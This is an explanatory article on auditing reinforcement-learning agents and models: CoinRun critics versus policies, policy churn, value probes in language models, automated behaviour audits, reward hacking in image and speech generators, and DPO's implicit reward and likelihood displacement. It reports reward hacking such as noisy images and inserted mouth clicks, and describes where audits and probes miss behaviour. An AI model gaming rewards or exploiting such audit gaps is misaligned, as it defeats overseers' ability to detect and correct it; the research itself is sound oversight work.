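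An audit of the critic would therefore have revealed that the coin didn't matter, but wrongly led the auditor to expect the agent to stop at the wall. To discover that the agent keeps going, someone has to watch it act in a level with a passable wall.

Langosco and colleagues point out that the policy could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation. This would be worse for an auditor than the opposite case, because the critic would pass the audit while the agent still behaved wrongly.

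However, the agent in the wall experiment had never been beyond an end wall in training, so the critic's low ratings there may be a response to unfamiliar images rather than a preference for the wall. The result shows that the critic and the policy respond differently to a new situation, but not that they disagreed in the levels they were trained on.

### Why the critic and the policy learned different things

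The CoinRun agent's critic and policy shared all but the last part of their network. The critic had to predict discounted reward. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.999, so a coin that gave a reward of 10 was worth 9.8 from 20 steps away and 8.2 from 200 steps away, before allowing for the risk of dying on the way. To predict this well, the critic needed to judge the distance to the end of the level, and the wall was a good clue. The policy only had to choose the next move, and moving right usually worked whether or not the wall was in view.

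The critic influences the policy's training only in situations that the agent visits, so nothing makes the two agree anywhere else.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what the policy and the critic each learn when they have separate networks. They trained PPO agents on the group of games that includes CoinRun. The critic's network held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than a shared network did, and the policy's network held 20% less.

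They illustrate the difference with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The policy only has to detect whether the current part is defective. A critic that predicts the total reward also has to track how many parts are left, which may depend on the level.

An agent with a more accurate critic can generalise worse. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examined agents whose critic and policy shared a network. Agents trained on more levels had less accurate critics at the end of training but did better on new levels. The paper attributes this to the shared network: learning to predict value precisely tends to make it memorise details of particular levels, which makes the policy worse on other levels.

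### Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin in the test levels, and higher percentages reduced it further. They measured this improvement in the agent's behaviour, not in the critic's ratings.

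If the critic's value estimates don't respond to the coin, the training data should include more levels where the coin and the wall are far apart. Adding these levels doesn't require a critic, because it changes only the training data, but a critic can help developers see that they need them.

A small amount of variety in training doesn't always stop an agent from relying on location. In a maze game, the researchers trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that an agent heading for the corner still gets rewarded when the cheese is nearby, whereas an agent running to the end of a level gets no reward for doing so when the coin is at the start.

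Armstrong and colleagues had a person choose the reward function instead. Their proprietary method, ACE, compares the training levels with new levels that carry no reward information and produces two candidate reward functions. The person looks at a high-scoring image for each function and chooses the right function. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels.

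### When the value estimate chooses the action

A Q-learning agent chooses actions directly from its value estimates, with no separate policy that could differ from them. If it rated standing at the wall above moving on, it would stay at the wall. An auditor who reads the estimates for a situation therefore knows what the agent will do next, unless it explores at random.

The estimates may still be unfaithful or inaccurate. A Q-learning agent trained on the original CoinRun levels would have the same trouble telling the coin from the end of the level. The Q-learning agents that drank the whisky acted on estimates that were too high.

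In a given situation, the agent's behaviour depends only on the order of its estimates. Adding 5 to both of the corridor agent's estimates for S2 would make them very inaccurate without changing what it does, whereas lowering only the higher one by 0.2 would reverse its choice. A network's average error is therefore a poor guide to how the agent will act.

With neural networks, this order can also change very quickly. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied two value-based agents on 15 Atari games. On average, a single update changed the highest-rated action in about 9% of situations for one agent and 6% for the other. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change that action in 10% of situations, the median guess was 1,000.

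Agents' preferred actions kept changing at about 5% per update late in training, even when an agent's scores had stopped improving. Most changes were between actions with different effects. At these rates, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action in a typical situation about a million times.

An audit of a Q-network therefore applies only to the version the auditor examined. This is not a problem if developers freeze the network before using it, but if the agent keeps learning, some findings may be wrong after the next update.

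Schaul and colleagues also tried letting the agent act on an older copy of its network, which they replaced only every 120,000 frames. An overseer could audit each copy before the agent used it. However, acting on an older copy lowered performance in some games, because the constant changes in preferred action help the agent explore.

### Critics for language models

A language model trained with GRPO has no critic to audit. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) says that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the success of DeepSeek's R1, partly because they considered the critics' value estimates unreliable.

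Researchers have recently taken new interest in critics. In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO, which trains a critic, generally did better than GRPO, which doesn't, when each update used few samples. GRPO often caught up or overtook PPO when each update used many, though it needed more samples per update to catch up on longer tasks. If developers choose algorithms based on these results, whether an auditor has a critic to examine will depend on the length of the task and the computing budget.

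Even when developers train a critic, they may not keep it. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reported that most researchers and engineers deployed only the policy after PPO training, and either didn't save the critic or didn't release it.

The critics that do exist vary in accuracy. When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will reach the right result. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated this probability by letting a model finish the same partial answers many times, then checked whether a standard PPO critic predicted if the probability would rise or fall between two points in an answer. The critic was right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, which is close to chance. In one answer, the model falsely stated that an equation had only one solution. This reduced its chance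 of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic's estimate rose slightly.

Larger critics may not solve this problem. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict a fixed model's success. The errors were similar at every size but varied sharply between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

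Shan and colleagues had more success with a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. An auditor could read this reasoning, which an ordinary critic doesn't provide. But the policy might behave as it does for reasons other than those the critic gives.

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for a carefully trained critic. The critic rated a randomly chosen correct finished answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one 96% of the time. This is consistent with the results in *TPPO*, because judging a finished answer is easier than noticing which step went wrong.

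The 96% figure also partly reflects which problems are hard. After the first 256 tokens of each answer, the critic could rank answers to different problems almost as well, but it ranked answers to the same problem little better than chance. The figure for answers to the same problem rose to 84% as the critic saw more of the reasoning. An auditor checking whether a critic can judge a model's conduct should therefore test it on different attempts at the same task.

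The same study shows how errors in a value estimate can change a model's behaviour when the estimate is used as the reward. Li and colleagues' critic gave longer answers lower scores, even among equally correct answers to the same problem. When the researchers trained the model on the critic's raw score, the model stopped reasoning because short answers scored better. They fixed this by correcting for length and reducing the score to pass or fail. An overseer who penalised a model for bad audit readings would face a similar risk.

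### Finding value information inside the model

Removing the critic still leaves some of the information it would provide. Each layer of a language model produces numbers called activations as the model processes text. Researchers can train a probe, a small model that is often a weighted sum, to predict some quantity from these activations.

In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) used such a probe in place of a critic during training. Their method, POISE, samples two answers to each prompt. For each answer, the probe uses the model's activations from before and after writing it, along with measures of the model's uncertainty, to predict the average reward for that prompt. Each prediction serves as the baseline for the other answer, because a baseline computed from an answer's own activations could bias the update.

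POISE outperformed an improved version of GRPO in training on six kinds of task, including mathematics, code and science. In a separate test on four models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, the probe was competitive with a critic as large as the model and often more accurate. The comparison favoured the probe somewhat, because it received information about a sampled answer that the critic did not.

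These results show that a model's activations contain information about how likely it is to succeed, but they provide less evidence about what the model is trying to do. A similar probe on the CoinRun agent might predict whether it would finish a level without revealing whether it was heading for the coin or the wall.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that a probe could predict success about as well from fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer as from all of them. They call these few "value neurons". The neurons' positions overlapped more than chance would predict between two models trained from the same base model with different reinforcement learning. This suggests that some of the structure was present before reinforcement learning began, in which case the choice between PPO and GRPO would not determine whether it exists.

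To find out whether the model uses these neurons, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero and gave the model a mathematics test. The table shows the average accuracy over four layers.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random selection | 74.6% |
| Selection by largest weights | 71.6% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |

For one of these layers, the researchers also tested the model's recall of facts, which hardly changed. They call the evidence preliminary, partly because some of the value neurons may have unusually large activations, which could make removing them more damaging. The result also doesn't show what the model uses these neurons for. It may need them to reason at all, but not use them to decide which outcome to aim for.

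### Testing whether the model acts on what a probe reads

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) showed this in image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but replacing those activations didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, even though a probe could recover little about the count.

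*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap in a language model. It examined a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones, and broke down what the probe reads into smaller features. Removing the features that best matched the probe often left the model's behaviour unchanged. When features were chosen partly by how active they were, removing them changed the behaviour nearly three times as often, but still in only 17.6% of cases.

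An auditor who wants to know whether an estimate influences behaviour therefore has to change the estimate and see whether the behaviour changes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) did this for preferences between tasks. The researchers repeatedly asked two models to choose which of two tasks to complete, and calculated a score for each task from the choices. They trained a probe to predict these scores from the models' activations. When they shifted the activations in the direction the probe had found, the models' choices changed.

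This is closer to an audit of what a model pursues than a prediction of its success at mathematics. The probe predicts choices, and the intervention shows that the probe's direction has some influence on them. Checking whether the model's preferences match what the developers intended also requires comparing its choices with a standard that the developers supply.

### Value Probes

Jao and Lampinen (2026) supply such a standard in *Value Probes* by having a probe predict unwanted behaviour instead of reward. They used automated audits, in which one language model holds simulated conversations with the model being examined. A third model, the judge, scores each turn from 0 to 1 for a particular behaviour, such as flattery, blackmail or disregard for animal welfare.

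The probe learns to predict the judge's current and later scores, with each later score multiplied by 0.9 for every turn of delay. If the judge gives three successive turns scores of 0, 0 and 1, the probe's targets are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the same as the values in the corridor. A high estimate therefore means the conversation may be approaching the behaviour, even if nothing bad has happened yet. The audit uses these estimates to decide which conversations to continue.

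Jao and Lampinen tested 18 behaviours on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. They compared the highest judge score each audit reached with that of a standard audit that used the same amount of text. Their method raised the average peak score by roughly half overall, with gains of up to 0.34 on the smallest model and 0.22 to 0.24 on the two larger ones.

Much of this gain came from exploring several conversations at once. When the audit chose at random which ones to continue, it still beat the standard audit by 0.15 to 0.24. Using the probe to choose added another 0.06 to 0.10. The probe did about as well as a large language model that read the conversations and predicted where they were heading, without the 288 extra model calls per audit.

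A well-behaved model produces few examples of bad behaviour to train a probe on. Jao and Lampinen therefore took conversations from the smallest model and recorded the larger models' activations on the same text. The resulting probes worked about as well as probes trained on the larger models' own conversations. They also improved audits of a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, where the average peak score was 0.79 with the probes and 0.68 with random selection.

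The peak score shows how far a model went in the worst simulated conversation the audit found, not how often it would behave that way in ordinary use. The audit also covers only behaviours that someone has named and the judge can recognise. An auditor who asked only about the coin and the wall would not have discovered that the CoinRun agent kept moving right. The method needs the model's activations, so outsiders can use it only on models whose weights are public.

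Jao and Lampinen have not tested whether what their probes measure causes the behaviour. They suggest shifting the activations along the probe's direction to test this. Causation matters less for their audit than it would for an audit of a critic, because the judge scores what the model wrote. A wrong probe estimate may direct the audit to the wrong conversations and cause it to miss a problem, but the estimate alone cannot produce a finding against the model.

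## Image generators trained through the reward or on its score alone

Developers train image generators in two ways, often with the same reward models. A policy gradient uses only the value of the reward. Direct backpropagation passes the reward's gradient back through the generator to compute how each parameter should change.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a policy outputs a single number a, which it draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Training adjusts the mean. The reward is −(a − 3)², which is highest when a is 3. Each method uses samples to estimate how fast the average reward rises as the mean increases:

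direct backpropagation: derivative of the reward = 6 − 2a
policy gradient: reward × ∇ log π(a) = −(a − 3)² × a

| Sample | Reward | Direct backpropagation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −16 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| Average | −10 | 6 | 6 |

Both estimates also average exactly 6 over all possible samples, so both methods raise the mean at the same average speed. The policy-gradient estimates vary much more, and the one from the sample at 1 lowers the mean. A policy gradient needs more than 50 times as many samples to estimate the average equally well, or about 20 times as many with a baseline of −10.

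Now suppose the reward is a person's verdict, which is 1 for any number above 1 and 0 otherwise. A slightly larger or smaller number nearly always gets the same verdict, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at exactly 1, where it doesn't exist. Direct backpropagation therefore leaves the mean at 0. The policy gradient still raises it. About 16% of samples are above 1, and they average about 1.53, so the average gradient estimate is 0.16 × 1.53, or about 0.24.

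A policy gradient can therefore use human verdicts, software tests and fixed rules directly. Direct backpropagation needs a differentiable stand-in, such as a network trained to predict the verdicts, and training then optimises the stand-in. Suppose the person would also reject any number above 4. Only about 1 in 30,000 of the policy's original samples is that large, so the network's training data probably include none. The network may then predict that larger numbers are always better, in which case direct backpropagation would push the mean past 4. With a policy gradient that used fresh verdicts from the person, the mean would settle at 2.5, the middle of the approved range. A policy gradient would also go wrong if developers replaced the person with the network, but it doesn't require them to.

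### DDPO and DRaFT

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in a series of steps, often 50, until an image remains. In 2023, Kevin Black and colleagues introduced DDPO (Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization), which treats the slightly cleaner image produced at each step as an action. The model draws this action from a normal distribution, as in the example above, but the action consists of thousands of numbers instead of one. After the last step, a reward function scores the finished image, and a policy-gradient update applies that score to every step.

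*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced an alternative called DRaFT. Each denoising step is differentiable, so DRaFT can trace the reward's gradient from the pixels back through the steps to the network's parameters. Going back through all 50 steps worked poorly because the gradients became very large. On HPSv2, a reward model trained on human preferences, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.270. Training through all 50 steps raised the score to 0.303, and training through only the last step raised it to 0.347. A version that repeats the last step with fresh noise to get a more precise gradient reached 0.354.

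Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT and DDPO on a network that rates the aesthetic quality of images from 1 to 10. DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4. The methods they compared first improved the images and then collapsed to producing very similar ones. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic network did not prevent this collapse in DRaFT. Rewarding differences between images made them more varied but less attractive.

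Much of DRaFT's gain was specific to the reward model it trained on. When Clark and colleagues trained the generator on PickScore, another model of human preferences, its HPSv2 score rose only to 0.287, a gain about a fifth as large as the one from training on HPSv2. Some of the gap may reflect differences in what the two models measure. Training on preferences also led the generator to draw detailed images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

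DDPO can train a generator to produce images with small JPEG files by using file size as the reward. Standard JPEG software isn't differentiable, so Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version and rewarded images that changed little when compressed by a fixed ratio. Images that change little usually have small files too, but training optimised this differentiable stand-in rather than file size itself.

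A differentiable stand-in for the reward is sometimes harder to build. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, discuss generators that design molecules and receive feedback from physical simulations. With direct backpropagation, developers have to collect data and train a differentiable reward model even if the simulation is already accurate, whereas PPO can use the simulation's results directly. Uehara and colleagues recommend backpropagation for its speed when a good differentiable reward already exists.

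### Whether reward gradients cause more reward hacking

After the same amount of training, direct backpropagation has often reached a higher reward than a policy gradient, and reward hacking gets worse as the reward rises. A generator trained by direct backpropagation, as in DRaFT, could therefore show more reward hacking only because training has raised its reward further. To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers have to compare generators at the same reward or at the same distance from the original model.

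In theory, two methods that use the same reward and the same KL penalty have the same best solution:

new probability of an image ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

With β = 0.05, if two images are equally likely before training and one scores 0.1 higher, the best solution makes that image 7.4 times as likely as the other. If the reward model overrates bad images by 0.1, the best solution produces them too often, whichever algorithm finds it. Differences between algorithms must come from how they approach this solution and when training stops.

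*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) suggests that a policy gradient is less prone than direct backpropagation to exploiting narrow flaws in the reward model. Direct backpropagation follows the reward model's gradient exactly for each sample, including in directions that raise the score without improving the image. A policy gradient follows it only on average, and the randomness in the policy's actions smooths out narrow flaws. Suppose a flaw adds 10 points to outputs within an interval 0.01 wide. A generator that always outputs the same number inside this interval gets all 10 points. A Gaussian policy with a variance of 1 lands there at most 0.4% of the time, so the flaw adds at most 0.04 to its average reward. The smoothing doesn't protect against broad flaws, such as a reward model's preference for saturated colours.

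Tighkhorshid and colleagues also compared the two methods experimentally. They trained generators to imitate, in 5 or 8 steps, the images a slower generator made in 50 or 256. The reward was the similarity between the two images, measured by either one or four image-recognition networks. The table shows the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the generated images and real photographs, where lower is better.

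| Dataset and reward | Policy gradient | Direct backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one network | 18.8 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, four networks | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| COCO, one network | 27.4 | 31.8 |
| COCO, four networks | 26.4 | 29.6 |

Both methods used the same reward function, starting point and training budget, but were not matched on the score they reached. The policy gradient did better in all four comparisons, although on ImageNet with four networks the gap was smaller than the variation between its training runs. The backpropagation runs used no randomness after the initial noise, and to save memory they passed the gradient through only some of the steps. The results favour the policy gradient for this task and budget, but they don't show that it exploits a reward less at the same score. The policy gradient's reward also kept rising after image quality stopped improving, and longer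 training produced visible reward hacking.

In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared generators at the same reward, but only for methods that don't use reward gradients. They measured how diverse each generator's images were when it reached an aesthetic score of 7. They then repeated the test with AdaScope, their own addition, which skips the earliest denoising steps during training and stops updating once later steps no longer improve the reward.

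| Method | Hours | Diversity | Hours with AdaScope | Diversity with AdaScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO | 9.5 | 0.412 | 4.4 | 0.604 |
| DDPO | 12.3 | 0.581 | 5.2 | 0.672 |
| DPOK | 14.8 | 0.623 | 7.0 | 0.674 |
| D3PO | 19.7 | 0.620 | 13.5 | 0.665 |

Without AdaScope, the two faster methods produced less diverse images than the two slower ones. AdaScope made every method faster and its images more diverse. Speed alone therefore doesn't determine how much diversity a generator loses in reaching a given reward.

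Researchers disagree about which denoising steps to train. Yan and colleagues skip the early steps because the image is still too noisy to connect with the final score. In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) start with a few early steps, which have more influence on the final image, and gradually add others. They report that DDPO's images became more cartoonish and over-saturated as the reward rose, while their method kept images photorealistic and matched the prompt better at every level of diversity. Both approaches avoid training every step equally from the start, which may explain why both improve on DDPO.

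### KL penalties and GARDO

A KL penalty, the usual remedy for reward hacking, may only delay it. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained image generators with PPO and a critic. Generators with a KL penalty took longer to reach a given reward, but at that reward they showed similar hacking to generators without one. *TMPO* (2026) argues that the penalty also does little to preserve diversity, because it limits how far a generator moves from the reference model but still leaves it maximising the reward.

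He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, tried to make the penalty more selective. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on GenEval, a program that checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. They measured quality with HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training. All the trained generators in the table received 2,000 training steps.

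| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Training on the score alone doesn't prevent reward hacking, since GRPO without a penalty raised the GenEval score by producing noisy images with blurred backgrounds. Adding the standard KL penalty preserved image quality but lowered the GenEval score, which fits Liang and colleagues' view that the penalty mainly slows training. GARDO matched the GenEval score of GRPO without a penalty and lost much less quality. Even with the same reward and family of algorithms, the amount of hacking depends on how developers apply the penalty.

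GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the highest suspicion scores. An image's suspicion score is the share of the batch that it beats on the training reward, minus the average share that it beats on two other reward models. For example, an image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but an average of only 30% on the other two models has a suspicion score of 0.65.

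GARDO also increases the updates for good images that differ from the others in their group. Without this component, diversity fell from 25.0 to 20.0 and the HPSv3 score from 9.27 to 8.61.

The gate can miss a flaw that all three reward models share. GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with the current generator, so that an outdated reference doesn't hold back training. The penalty then no longer limits the generator's total distance from the original model, which matters to an overseer who has tested only the original.

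He and colleagues found another source of hacking in GRPO's formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four similar images score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the last one gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a single correct answer among four would get. A meaningless difference therefore has as much effect as an important one. Removing the division helped only a little, raising the HPSv3 score of GRPO without a KL penalty from 6.73 to 6.91.

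Combining rewards is another partial remedy. When Liang et al. trained on GenEval alone, the generator drew the right objects but often left out the background. Adding a human-preference reward restored richer scenes and delayed the hacking, but the hacking returned with enough training. He et al. found that a weighted mix of rewards slowed progress on the main reward.

Clark and colleagues found a remedy for DRaFT that developers can apply after training. DRaFT uses LoRA, which stores the changes from training in a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. Multiplying the added weights by a number below 1 moves the generator part of the way back to the original. When the researchers trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore to check how well the improvement carried over, scaling the weights worked better than either a KL penalty or stopping early. It also needed only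 one training run, whereas each strength of KL penalty needed its own. Developers can make the same adjustment to a generator trained with a policy gradient if they use LoRA, as He and colleagues did.

### Reward gradients in speech synthesis

Speech systems based on language models generate discrete sound tokens, and a choice between tokens has no derivative. DiffRO replaces the choice with a smooth approximation, so developers can pass gradients back from a reward model that recognises emotions. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *RRPO* that a system trained this way learned to insert mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which the reward model wrongly scored as emotion.

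Their method, RRPO, keeps direct backpropagation but trains the reward model to be harder to fool, using three techniques:

- **Softer labels.** With five emotions, the target for the correct one is 0.92 instead of 1, which discourages overconfident scores.
- **Mixed recordings.** Part of one recording is laid over another, and the target combines their labels. This makes the score change more gradually between emotions.
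- **Adversarial training.** The program uses the reward model's own gradient to find the small change to its internal representation that most increases its error, then trains it to give the right answer anyway.

Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated the resulting speech on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Imitation of emotional recordings | 3.52 | 3.72 |
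| DiffRO | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| RRPO | 3.78 | 3.81 |

DiffRO made the speech more emotional but slightly less natural than the original. The difference in naturalness is within the margin of error, so the clicks are better evidence of hacking than the ratings. RRPO improved both ratings. The reward model's accuracy also rose from 64.4% to 81.7% on one set of unfamiliar Mandarin recordings, but only from 66.0% to 68.0% on English recordings.

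Wang and colleagues argue that precise gradients amplify flaws in a reward model. Their experiment doesn't test this claim, because they did not also train the system with a policy gradient on the same reward model. The experiment does show that developers can reduce reward hacking by improving the reward model without changing the training algorithm.

### What an overseer can do with a reward gradient

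For an image, the reward gradient has a number for each pixel, which is how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. An overseer could use these numbers to see which parts of the image affect the score, but they measure sensitivity to small changes, not how much each part contributed. In the one-dimensional example, the derivative at 3 is zero even though the reward is highest there. An overseer can calculate the gradient for any differentiable reward model, even if developers train the generator with DDPO.

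The speed of direct backpropagation also helps developers find flaws in a reward before they rely on it. Clark and colleagues trained a generator to draw a requested animal, such as a mouse, so that an image classifier would label it a cat. The generator kept the mouse's shape but gave the animal cat-like fur, which revealed that the classifier relied heavily on texture. When they instead rewarded images that were hard to compress, the generator eventually drew an octopus with more than eight arms.

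An overseer can use a differentiable detector as a penalty. Clark and colleagues penalised images of a farmers' market whenever an object detector found people in them. Most images included people before training, but afterwards the images showed only vegetables. When the penalty came from a classifier for sexual content, the prompt "swimsuit" produced pictures of swimsuits laid flat instead of worn. A policy gradient could use the same detectors, though it would need more samples. With either method, the generator might learn to draw people that the detector misses, so someone would have to check the images independently.

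Reward gradients can also guide a generator after training. Liang and colleagues' critic predicts the final reward from a partly denoised image. At each step, they calculate the gradient of this prediction and shift the image in the direction that should raise the reward. This works even for rewards with no useful derivative, such as GenEval, because the critic is differentiable. A critic normally has no influence once training ends, but here an overseer could change the images by correcting the critic or adjusting the strength of the guidance. Errors in the critic can also distort the images.

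## The reward hidden inside a model trained with DPO

With DPO, the only reward an overseer can examine is the implicit reward, which is calculated from the trained model's own probabilities. By contrast, an image generator and its reward model are separate networks, so developers can test or replace one without changing the other.

### From the KL-penalised objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective as PPO training on human preferences: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference). The best policy, π*, has the same form as it did for image generators:

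π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is an answer, π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this is the maximum, rewrite the objective in terms of π*. It becomes

β log Z(x) − β × KL(policy ‖ π*)

The policy has no effect on the first term. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the policy equals π*.

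Calculating π* this way is impractical for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the equation for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The standard preference formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

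P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ( β log [π*(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π*(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and adjusts that policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is how developers normally fit a reward model, except that the reward is written in terms of the policy's probabilities. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, and the difference between them is the margin.

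Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 0.1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Their implicit rewards are then 0.1 × log(0.73/0.5) = 0.038 and 0.1 × log(0.27/0.5) = −0.062. These differ by 0.1, just as the true rewards do, but both are 0.062 too low because they leave out β log Z(x). That term varies from prompt to prompt, so an auditor can compare the implicit rewards of two answers to the same prompt, but not those of answers to different prompts.

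The auditor also needs the reference model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) reports that when it isn't available, evaluators treat the reference probability of every answer as 1, which leaves only the policy's own probability. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a good answer from −40 to −38 and lowers that of a bad one from −30 to −36. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.6, so the good answer ranks higher. Without the reference model, the bad answer ranks higher because its log-probability is −36, compared with −38 for the good one.

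### A margin that hides a falling probability

The table shows two possible results of training on the same pair of answers with β = 0.1.

| | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, chosen | −40 | −35 | −45 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −42 | −52 | −62 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Margin | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
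| Predicted preference for chosen | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The chosen answer is 148 times as likely as before in outcome A and 1/148 as likely in outcome B. The loss is the same because it depends only on the margin. The next update also has the same weight, β × σ(−1.5), or about 0.018, so training makes no extra correction for the chosen answer's lower probability in outcome B.

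Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It occurs when the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers both fall. Since probabilities add up to 1, other answers must have become more likely, and the loss has no term for them. Displacement is harmless if those answers are as good as the chosen one. If those answers are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite, Razin and colleagues call the displacement catastrophic. A developer who watches only the loss, or the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, can't tell whether the displacement is harmless or catastrophic.

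Even when the chosen answers become more likely overall, most of the margin may come from the rejected answers becoming less likely. *ACPO* (2026) tracked the implicit rewards of a model that takes both images and text. The reward for chosen answers rose briefly and then fell to about 2, while the reward for rejected answers fell to −25. The chosen answers were still more likely than before training, but they contributed only about 2 points of the 27-point margin. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both chosen and rejected answers also became much less likely on test data, so the drop in likelihood is not limited to the training data.

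### How training on "No" can produce "Yes"

A DPO update that makes the rejected answer less likely can also make the chosen answer less likely, because answers share parameters in a neural network. If each answer had its own parameter, every update would make the chosen answer more likely.

Suppose a model places words on a scale of how negative they are, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2, and training can only shift the model along this scale. Training can then favour "No" over "Never" only by shifting the model towards the low end of the scale, which favours "Yes" even more. If the model starts with 90% on "No" and 5% on each of the others, a shift that widens the gap between the log-probabilities of "No" and "Never" by 2 lowers "No" to 25% and raises "Yes" to 75%.

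Real models represent each word with a long list of numbers instead of one, but the calculation is similar. Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-word answers, the words that gain most are those whose representations point in the direction of the chosen word's representation minus the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, including the meaning that made the chosen word right.

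Researchers trained three language models on one prompt at a time, with a single token as each answer. This ruled out long answers and interference between many examples, to which earlier explanations had attributed displacement, the fall in a preferred answer's probability during training. The probability of the preferred token still dropped by at least 21 percentage points in every case. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

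Another explanation, the squeezing effect, concerns how DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes DPO as moving probability from nearly all answers to the one that was already most likely. The two explanations are compatible, because a word gains probability only if the update favours it, and a word that is already likely takes a larger share of what the others lose.

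### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also found displacement in safety training. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and trained them with DPO to refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of requests, both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose between them.

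After training, Gemma's refusal rate had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests that the models hadn't trained on. Training only on pairs in which both answers were refusals also lowered the rate, even though anyone who read those pairs in advance would have found nothing harmful in them.

Developers can find the risky pairs before training, however. Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

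CHES = (sum for chosen) · (sum for rejected) − ‖sum for chosen‖²

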